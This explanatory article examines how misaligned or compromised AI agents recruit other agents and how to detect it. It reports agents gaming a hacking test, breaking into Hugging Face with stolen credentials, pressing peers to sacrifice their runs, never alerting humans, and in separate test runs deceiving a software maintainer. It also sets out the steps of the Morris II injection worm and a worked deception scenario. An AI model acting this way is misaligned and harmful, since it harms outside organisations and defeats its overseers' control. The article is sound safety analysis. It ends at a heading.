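# How a misaligned or compromised AI agent recruits other agents, and how recruitment can be detected

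## What is recruitment between AI agents, and how does it differ from a self-copying prompt?

In AI safety, recruitment is a deliberate attempt by one AI agent to get another to adopt or serve its aim, using an approach tailored to that agent. The aim must be one that the people responsible for the agents never intended. A self-copying prompt, which is a better-documented danger, is a piece of text that spreads through a network because each agent that reads it writes it out again. Both can turn one faulty agent into many, but a filter that catches copied text can miss recruitment, because the recruiting agent can change its argument to suit each target.

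An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code shell (a window for running commands on a computer) or a message channel. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent given a task such as finding out why last night's backup failed runs a command, reads the result, changes its plan and tries something else until it finishes or gives up. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps a state from one turn to the next and can change its surroundings by calling tools or communicating with other agents.

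Many AI agents now work with other agents. Personal assistants arrange appointments for their owners, and in CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system that repairs security flaws in software, a critique agent checks each proposed patch before a human sees it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025), the source of both examples, distinguishes two ways agents affect each other. They can send direct messages, much like email or office chat, or they can act in a shared environment or workspace, where one agent edits a file, opens a ticket or leaves a note on a board and another finds it later. Unlike a message, a note in a workspace often has no addressee, so it's harder to tell whom, if anyone, it was meant for.

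An agent's peer is another agent with no formal authority over it. Many systems also contain an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents, which are supposed to follow its directions. A peer has to ask for what it wants done, and usually has to give a reason. Every agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Collusion is cooperation between agents for an advantage that their principals did not intend and would not accept, and recruitment is one way it can begin.

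### Misaligned agents, compromised agents, and their need for help

A misaligned agent pursues an aim that its developer or operator did not intend and that arose from its own training or reasoning. For example, if a developer rewards a coding agent whenever the tests pass, the agent might learn to delete the tests that fail. A compromised agent is one that an outside attacker steers, for instance through text planted in what it reads. A hotel's web page might contain a line telling any AI to forward the customer's passport scan, and a booking agent that opens the page might obey. Such a line is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

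Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make much the same distinction when they classify attackers by the source of their intent. The aim may come from human operators, it may emerge from a learned policy or a badly specified reward, or people may set a goal and leave the agent to work out the rest. They concede that the damage can look identical in all these cases, but they separate them because the remedies differ. Access controls help against a hostile user, while a fault that came from training requires changing the reward or monitoring the learned policy.

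Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a misaligned or compromised agent has more reason to influence or coerce others when its goal is ambitious. Such a goal takes more computing power, intelligence and privileges than one agent is likely to have, so an agent pursuing it alone will often fail. Permissions are the clearest example. Good security practice gives each agent only the access its task requires, so an agent that aims to read the payroll may be able to do so only through another agent that already has access.

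An agent may also lack skills that another agent has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that doesn't. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. An adversary divided the work, and the capable model did only the pieces that looked harmless, without adopting the harmful aim. Still, the gap gives some idea of how much a second agent can add. A second agent also provides cover, because no single agent need look responsible when several each do part of the work.

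But asking another agent for help is risky, because that agent may refuse or tell a human. Extra agents may also add less than expected. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents did, after adjusting for the amount of text each processed. He expects real attacks to gain more from agents working in parallel. Still, an agent with a modest aim and sufficient permissions has little reason to recruit others.

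### How an injection worm spreads

An injection worm is injected text that makes each agent that reads it pass the same text on. The standard example is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built as a demonstration in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. It is now dated, and it attacked simple email assistants that draft replies using old mail. Such an assistant stores incoming messages in a database. When its user wants a reply, the assistant searches the database for relevant messages and adds them to the language model's input along with the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

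*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the text of the worm into three parts. The first is a jailbreak, which is wording designed to override the model's rules and give the text priority over other instructions. The second is an order to reproduce the text in the output, and the third is an order to do something harmful. Together they form the payload, the fixed content that the worm carries and copies.

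1. The attacker sends an email containing the payload. The recipient's assistant stores it automatically, and the recipient need not click on anything.
2. Some time later the recipient asks for a draft on a related subject. The search brings up the poisoned email with several innocent ones, and the model reads them all.
3. The model obeys the payload. It writes a reply that includes private details from the other messages, and it writes the payload into the reply as well.
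4. The reply goes out to somebody new, whose own assistant stores it, and the cycle starts again there.

Nassi, quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, likewise says that in the last step the reply infects a new host once it is stored in the new client's database. In a variant, the researchers hid the payload in an image and got the assistant to forward the image to more people.

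Cohen and his co-authors tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. This controlled test showed that such a worm is feasible, but nobody observed it on public email. The worm depends on an application that stores, retrieves and processes a stranger's text without asking anyone.

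The payload spreads in messages the user was going to send anyway, so the cycle doesn't depend on who the next victim is.

### Three tests for recruitment

Recruitment differs in structure from a self-copying prompt, and three tests identify it. The selection test is whether the sender chose this target for something about it, such as a permission it holds. A notice sent to every agent fails this test. The adaptation test is whether the sender changes its message in response to the target's replies. The reasoning test is whether the target adopts the sender's aim, or a task that serves it, through its own reasoning instead of copying a string.

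Selection and adaptation are things the sender does, so an agent that chooses a peer and argues with it for an hour has attempted recruitment even if the peer refuses. The reasoning test adds that the attempt has to work through the target's reasoning. A target that falls for a lie meets this test because it reasoned its way to the action, though from false premises, and it serves the recruiter's aim without knowing what that aim is.

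The tests can't separate recruitment from ordinary teamwork. A well-behaved agent that needs a database query also picks the colleague with database access, rephrases its request after a misunderstanding, and lets the colleague decide. An exchange that meets the tests is recruitment when the sender is also misaligned or compromised and the aim is one the principals did not intend. The two are therefore hard to tell apart from the form of the messages alone.

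### The same harm, reached twice

An invented retailer runs three agents. One handles customer email, one writes the weekly sales report, and one makes backups, so it can export the whole customer database. In both versions of the story, the harm is that the database ends up on an outside server.

In the first version, a stranger emails customer service. The email contains a paragraph disguised as a system notice, with instructions to copy the notice into whatever the reader writes next and to send the customer table to a certain address. The email agent summarises the complaint in a ticket and includes the notice. The report agent reads the week's tickets and copies the notice into its report, but does no other damage because it has no access to the database. The backup agent reads the report to see whether its schedule has changed, finds the notice, and exports the table.

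In the second version, the report agent acts without any message from a stranger. Training has left it pursuing accurate forecasts above all else, and it could make better ones by processing the customer records on a large rented machine, which its operator forbids. It sees from the permission list in the shared workspace that only the backup agent can export, so it asks that agent for a copy. The backup agent answers that exports need a manager's ticket. The report agent drops the request and instead says that a recovery drill is due this quarter, that the drill requires a real backup at another site, and that last quarter's ticket still covers it. The backup agent objects that the site's address is not on the approved list. The report agent then quotes a line about resilience from the backup agent's own instructions and adds that a failed drill would count against the backups. The backup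 agent concludes that the drill falls within its duties and exports the customer records.

The worm fails all three tests. The notice reached the backup agent because of how reports circulate, not because anyone chose that agent, and it would have gone on to a fourth agent and a fifth. Its wording was the same each time, and no reply could have changed it. The report agent passed it on too, though it could contribute nothing to the theft. The recruiter, by contrast, targeted the backup agent for its permission and changed the message twice to meet an objection, and the export followed from reasoning, though it was bad reasoning based on false information. A search of the retailer's records for repeated text would find the worm's notice in the email, the ticket and the report, but would find nothing in the recruiter's case.

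If the backup agent had agreed at once, the adaptation test would have been inconclusive, because a single request followed by consent looks the same whether or not the report agent was prepared to argue. An investigator would have to find out how the report agent behaves when another agent refuses.

### What "deliberate" can mean for a language model

The definition calls recruitment deliberate, but we can apply it without settling the disagreement over whether language models intend anything. Hammond and colleagues borrow a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to ascribe goals and intentions to a system only when doing so helps predict its behavior. By that rule, the report agent recruits deliberately if assuming it is trying to get the database exported predicts its messages better than other explanations do, such as that it is repeating phrases from its input.

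An observer can check the hypothesis against the report agent's behavior. If the hypothesis is right, the agent will respond to a refusal by trying another way to the same end. It will approach only agents that have export rights, and it will stop once the export has gone through. If somebody gives it export rights of its own, it will not write to the backup agent at all. Checking these predictions doesn't require any view about inner experience. The agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, may provide further evidence, but the rule applies without it.

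Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate language models. They then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the model was led to expect that another language model would score the reviews, it tried an injection in 4% of cases and got the scorer to return 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried one when it expected human scorers. When told to get the lowest score instead, it used an injection to get minus 1,000, although its training documents contained no example of using one to lower a score.

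So the model adapted its method to its audience and goal, which is the pattern the prediction rule tests for. But this is weak evidence about recruitment, because the rate is low, the model is old and small, the trick came from the training documents, and there were no replies to adapt to. The rule also can't always show whether an attempt was deliberate. After one message and one answer, rival hypotheses may predict the record equally well.

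### Mixed cases

Imitation is the most common false positive. An agent sees its peers taking a forbidden shortcut in a shared workspace and takes it too. It may even use their behaviour as a justification, as an OpenAI agent did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face when it gave "peers doing it" as grounds for continuing. But no peer selected that agent or responded to its doubts, so the case lacks the selection and adaptation that recruitment requires. It would count as recruitment only if a peer had staged the behaviour for that particular agent. Anderson describes a case even further from recruitment, in which the influence comes from the shared environment rather than from another agent. For example, a passage in a code repository or on a popular website triggers misbehaviour in every agent that encounters it.

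An attack can combine both mechanisms. Suppose an attacker plants a prompt that orders an agent to win over whichever other agent controls payments, using any argument that works. The attacker's step is prompt injection. The agent's step is recruitment, because the agent picks the target and fits the argument to it, although this recruiter is compromised rather than misaligned. It makes sense to judge each step in such a chain separately. If the recruited agent then persuades others, the same goal spreads in different words each time.

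Some recent worms come close to recruitment. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a self-replicating attack spreads from agent to agent in a production-scale ecosystem, and each victim concludes that the hostile directives are legitimate coordination updates. That conclusion is a kind of judgement, so the reasoning test gives a less clear answer than it does for Morris II. But a directive that each victim passes on unchanged to whichever agent comes next still fails the tests of selection and adaptation, so it counts as a worm. The program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) adapts a great deal. A language model directs it through a contained test network and works out an attack for each machine. It exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published advisories as it went. However, it spreads by breaking into computers,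 not by persuading other agents.

Recruitment also differs from delegation, in which an orchestrator assigns work to the agents under it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to split a spying campaign into innocent-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Those agents served an aim they couldn't see, much as a deceived recruitment target does. But this was delegation for a bad purpose, because their instructions came from an orchestrator rather than a peer.

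Finally, copies of one model may reach the same plan without communicating. Hammond and colleagues explain this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent facing a near copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Two agents assigned to check each other's work could reason the same way and both let faults through.

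AI agents could collude tacitly, meaning without communicating. Much simpler systems seem to do this. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. Decisions can align because of a common cause as well as through communication. Recruitment requires a sender, so when there is none, a search for a recruiter would find nothing, however great the harm.

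### The warnings of 2025

Two works described the threat before the incidents of 2026. One, by Hammond and colleagues, divided the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and warned that agents acting together, whether or not they meant to collude, might end up with harmful abilities or aims that none of them has alone. It also noted that several promising safety methods use one AI system to oversee or attack another, and depend on the two not cooperating. An agent that recruits its overseer defeats such a method. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in February 2025 that much of this was conjecture, and that they knew of no example of advanced AI agents acting as a collective agent in this way.

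Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible, before those threats have been widely seen. They mainly argue that security does not compose, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. They warn of coordinated swarm attacks and secret collusion, including through steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. Their closest description of recruitment is in a later revision, which cites work from 2026. They note that defenders who find several compromised computers on a network usually assume the worst case, that a single adversary controls them all. With agents, they add, an attacking coalition can also grow, either by attacking more agents directly or by "inducing them to align with the coalition's objectives". These two routes correspond fairly well to infection and recruitment.

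After the July 2026 attack, Anderson judged that the threats in both works had become real. But much of what he describes is imitation, which does not meet the selection and adaptation tests.

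## What happened when AI agents recruited one another in 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages during a security test, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents recruited others by looking for peers with little left to lose and pressing them to risk their own tasks for the good of the group. But the recruiters mainly wanted help cheating on the test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have joined because they read about the opportunity on a shared message board.

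The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

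### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must exploit to capture a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used to break in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs, and OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

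OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in a place where other agents could find it. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

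The agents with impossible tasks all needed a way to pass without doing what the task asked. Within four hours they had a universal cheat that let them work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, according to the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They called an agent that had already seen its flag in this way "poisoned".

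The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Because the agents believed the check existed, they spent days looking for ways to get past it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board, and early the next morning it took data from the company's servers. Another agent posted a reproduction of the method, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped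 running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The coordinator and its recruiters

Much of the recruiting traces back to an agent that arrived about ten hours after the board opened. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could run for much longer. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the bracketed text replaces part of the name that OpenAI redacted). PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which began distributing work to other agents. PHASEONE[big] had written in its chain of thought that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything".

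PHASEONE[big] had a great deal of influence over hundreds of other agents. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share began nearer 20% and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample was small, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and an agent that receives an assignment doesn't necessarily carry it out.

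PHASEONE[big] had an ordinary task like the other agents, and its only claim to a special role was that PHASEONE10841 had chosen it as a successor. Nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. It was therefore a peer of the agents it directed, and its assignments were requests, although Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which could also have made its copies more likely to comply.

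Some of PHASEONE[big]'s experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. In one kind, an agent had to submit its work, which ended its run, so that agents still on the board might learn something about the scorer. In another, an agent had to bring down the program it was supposed to break into, with no way to restore it if the plan failed. Wijk and colleagues call these self-risking experiments. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a "recruiter", which looked for agents with little budget left and convinced them to take part.

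On 9 July an agent called 49903 proposed the experiments on the scorer, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried them straight away without being recruited. A few got a signal back from the scorer, which showed that the idea could work, but interest then faded. PHASEONE[big] later read the reports and revived the project. It put three agents in charge at different times and told them to find others that were running out of budget. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July the project gained a new subject, URI23816B, and a dozen or more agents sent it suggestions and code. After URI23816B submitted its work, the board received the beginning of the command that runs the scorer.

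Some agents were willing to take the risk before anyone approached them. Recruitment gave the project new subjects after the first volunteers had gone, and it let the coordinator direct them towards a question it wanted answered. The result was modest, but an agent working alone could not have got it, because its run would have ended before the answer arrived.

### What recruiters said to reluctant agents

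In the best-documented exchange, an agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment on its own target program. Its reasoning at the time was "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, then asked it to honour its commitment and pressed it to go ahead, writing "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". The "oracle" seems to be the information the experiment would produce.

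KAM1196A hesitated, writing in its chain of thought that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It weighed this against fairness, consistency and the value of the result to many other agents, and concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it then ran the experiment. They also reconstructed the message from ARVO36861B from two pieces and are not certain they did so correctly.

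EARLY[big] had more to lose because it still had a very large budget, although it was already poisoned. It objected that ending its run would help the team but forfeit its own chance. Other agents told it to sacrifice itself immediately. It then agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found this case late and could not determine how the experiment went.

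In both cases, the argument that worked was that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. This was false because a poisoned agent could have submitted its flag and passed, so the agents that agreed were giving up something valuable. The recruiters apparently believed the argument too, so this looks like a shared mistake rather than a lie.

Recruiters did not always hide the danger. One agent approved an experiment only if the agent running it would accept "permadeath", meaning its target program might never come back. The agent running it considered itself poisoned and beyond repair, and went ahead. In another case, an agent called 62370 urged 53927 to try something that might crash it permanently. It told 53927 to back up its notes first and warned that 53927 was risking its small remaining budget. 53927 announced the experiment to the board and never reported back. Within ten minutes other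 agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, and 53927's transcript ends right after its attempt. The message from 62370 was labelled as an answer, so 53927 may have raised the idea itself, which would make 62370's message more encouragement than recruitment.

### How the three tests apply

The recruiters pass the selection test, because they looked for agents with little budget left. There is also some evidence that they adapted their messages to their targets. When KAM1196A tried to delay, the recruiter responded to its reluctance by reminding it of its promise and arguing that it had nothing to lose, according to the reply that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed. For most of the other attempts, the adaptation test is inconclusive because the published record contains only a message and a decision.

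The evidence for the reasoning test is unusually good, because KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both wrote out the costs and benefits before they agreed, and neither simply repeated what it had read. The recruiters were trying to cheat the test, which OpenAI did not intend, and no outside attacker was steering them. They were therefore misaligned agents by the definition used here, and what they did was recruitment.

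PHASEONE[big]'s behavior also matched the prediction rule for deliberate action. If it was trying to learn about the scorer, it should have kept going when the early attempts failed and looked for subjects that were in a position to take part, and it did both.

However, these targets were about as easy to recruit as possible. They were already on the board, most of them ran on the same model as the recruiters, and they already shared the recruiters' aim of getting past the scorer. The recruiters only had to persuade them to make a sacrifice for it. The July evidence is therefore of little use in judging whether a misaligned agent could persuade a well-behaved peer to misbehave.

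### Why so many agents joined the attack

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly took part, though some may have only done so briefly. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and to tag the reasons in their chains of thought, where most agents gave several.

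| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

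Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. That figure probably overstates recruitment, since an agent that picks an open job off the board is also dividing labour. The same AI readers chose one main motive for each agent. They judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully.

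The rush was mostly a response to news. After 38148c got data out of Hugging Face, the agent MARB051 posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Because the alert went to everyone, it fails the selection test. Many of the agents that answered it had little idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful to share. JAN183411, which later became one of the main coordinators, reasoned that old logs might contain "novel exploration" and that it had a large budget for helping others.

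JAN183411 and LILY also assigned individual agents to particular parts of the attack. PHASEONE[big], which was not one of the main coordinators, sent some assignments in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest when nobody found a connection. Some of these messages may count as recruitment, but an assignment to an agent that has already joined doesn't explain why it joined. The strongest candidate for recruitment came earlier. Wijk and colleagues suspect that 38148c was acting on a request from MARB051 when it found the credentials, because its reasoning mentions a need to report back to MARB051. If so, that request helped start the attack.

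OpenAI gives messages between peers a larger role. It blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages to peer models that caused them to "deviate from their goal". That description could equally fit a notice that every agent reads or an appeal to one agent, so we can't tell from it how much of the attack was recruitment.

### Agents that declined, and the absence of reports to humans

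Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face machines. It left the machines alone but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

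Deference to peers could also prevent harm, depending on which peer answered. One agent had gained access to someone's email credentials and was considering sending a polite message to the owner of a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had earlier opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its job. Others wrote that they had no way to reach anybody, though they did not look for one. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the board, with the same group that was committing the misconduct.

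None of these doubts about the attack was a reply to a recruiter. In the recruitment cases, KAM1196A came closest to refusing when it asked for a delay, but it gave in. Wijk and colleagues do not count how many agents the recruiters approached or how many turned them down, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Successful recruitment is also easier to notice because it ends in a dramatic experiment, while a target that ignores a message may leave no trace.

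### Who the 90% figure describes

The 533 agents were a highly selected group, so their behavior doesn't show that nine in ten AI agents will join an attack when their peers do. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nearly all the transcripts come from a search for agents that had used the board. To be among the 533, an agent had to look for a way around its task, find the board, and still be active there when the attack began, which excluded agents that stuck to their instructions.

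According to OpenAI's figures, tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The agents that faced the choice about Hugging Face were therefore largely persistent ones that were stuck on their tasks.

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. That percentage doesn't measure how readily agents join, because most of the others never saw the board and so had no invitation to accept or refuse. To measure that, someone would have to show the same messages to a random sample of agents and count how many took part. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the research model because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

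Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so a single quirk of its training could account for most of their decisions. The 533 agents are therefore not independent cases in the way 533 people would be. A different model might respond quite differently to the same board.

The investigation has other weaknesses that bear on recruitment. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The coordination may therefore look more impressive than it was. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Wijk and colleagues also searched for large joint projects and team structures, where evidence of recruitment would probably turn up, but had no time to read much of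 the results.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that no redaction hid information important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps are small enough that the main account is probably right. The individual cases of recruitment are less certain, because each depends on a handful of messages that are hard to interpret.

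### The wiki posts

Agents had also been pooling their work on the public internet before the July incident. collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts, most of them on an old and nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents that wrote them were apparently working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question and very little for the later ones, so knowing the later questions in advance was a great advantage. Many agents were given questions that others had already answered.

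The first posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. On 16 June the agents began to message one another in earnest, and over the next week they made around 13,000 edits. They asked for answers, pooled results, and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent posted a workaround, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. The analysts behind the site call this collusion, and it fits the definition used here.

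These posts are much weaker evidence of recruitment, because an answer on a public page helps whoever reads it, and anyone who has answers can respond to a request for them. Some messages may have singled out particular agents, but the published analysis gives no case in which one agent chose another and kept trying to persuade it until it agreed. The reasoning test can't be applied, because the analysts could see only what the agents posted and not their chains of thought. The second agent may simply have copied the technique because it was useful.

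The analysts also had to infer whose agents these were. Many called themselves OpenAI agents, and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from OpenAI's own addresses began on 21 June, a day before the posting stopped. This is good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but neither OpenAI nor METR explicitly mentions the wiki in its report on the July incident. The analysts believe these were different agents from those that attacked Hugging Face.

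### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

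One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it created, and later agents found and used them. AISI does not say which model this agent ran on, though the figures suggest it was Mythos 5.

Work from one run did carry over into others, and the offer to collaborate went further than leaving a file behind. On the published facts, this was information sharing with an open invitation attached. The author addressed the invitation to anyone working on the same challenge, and AISI describes no replies that the author could have adapted to. The later agents may have considered the offer, or they may just have picked up tools that happened to be useful.

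The same challenge produced a much closer match to recruitment, but the target was human. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused. The agent had selected its target and changed its approach when it met resistance, neither of which happened in the messages to other agents. It also tried to reach AI systems by planting instructions where it expected coding assistants to read them, which is prompt injection rather than recruitment.

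## How well can one agent persuade, deceive or pressure another?

AI agents can often change what another agent decides, and they do it best when they are allowed to lie. The July incident couldn't show this clearly, because the recruiters there approached peers that already shared their aim. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested influence between agents with different aims. Success varied widely between pairs of models. Every influencer had been told to influence the other agent, so the results show what agents can do to one another, but not how often they would try.

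### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of influence by what each changes in the target's decision. Persuasion uses information, arguments or framings to make the target prefer the requested action. Deception gives the target false information to reason from. Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening or imposing penalties. An AI agent may not be able to suffer, but another agent may be able to interfere with the tools, performance record and task completion it relies on.

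In the invented retailer example, the report agent used deception when it made up a recovery drill to get the customer database exported. It could have tried persuasion by arguing, truthfully, that a copy at a second site protects against fire, or coercion by threatening to report the backup agent for negligence. Any of these could meet the reasoning test for recruitment. Deception also requires the recruiter to know what the target cannot check and to keep its story consistent.

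Smith and colleagues paired an influencer with a target in each experiment and instructed the influencer to reach a goal by persuasion, deception or coercion. Influencers told to persuade were forbidden to invent facts, those told to deceive could claim whatever helped, and those told to coerce had tools for imposing penalties. The target's instructions stayed the same throughout. In baseline runs, the same models did the same job without being told to exert undue influence, so the difference between the two kinds of run is the effect of that instruction. The agents were peers in two of the five settings.

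### Redirecting a peer's research

One peer setting, a small research project, tested only persuasion. Two agents worked on how a strong model can learn from a weaker one, a standard problem in AI safety. They shared files, a leaderboard and a forum but could not message each other directly. The target began with its own line of research, such as giving more weight to training examples the weaker model was confident about.

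The influencer posed as an ordinary colleague with its own project, but the only job in its prompt was to get the target to abandon its line of research. It had to do this through its forum posts, without fabricating results or revealing its goal. Some influencers also received a list of tactics, such as presenting the new direction as the natural next step from the target's work, or arguing that the target's gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

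The agents took turns for up to 16 sessions. A language model then read the target's record and scored from 0 to 1 how far the target had moved towards the direction the influencer was promoting. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction. Targets with an honest colleague changed direction in 0–16% of runs, depending on the pair of models. The instruction to persuade raised this rate by 21.36 percentage points on average.

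Results varied widely around that average. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to influence a copy of itself, the rate rose by over 62 percentage points from a baseline of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on at least two of the three target models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or no effect. Some of the weak results may be due to influencers' reluctance, since Smith and colleagues counted every run in which the influencer received the instruction, whether or not it tried hard.

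Persuasion also took time. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as influencer and GPT-5.4 mini as target, the target changed direction in 20% of runs that lasted 8 sessions and 64% of those that lasted 16. Only 15 runs lasted 8 sessions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But longer runs plausibly help, because they give the influencer more chances to read the target's latest posts, respond to them and repeat its case.

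This experiment resembles recruitment more closely than the others do, because the influencer had no authority over the target and could adapt its posts to the target's work. However, the experimenters chose the target, so the influencer never had to decide whom to approach. The result also depends on one language model's judgement of how far the target moved, and Smith and colleagues' human checks of their graders covered only the other four settings. A target that switched may also have had good reasons, since researchers ought to change direction when a colleague posts something more promising.

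### Negotiating a meeting

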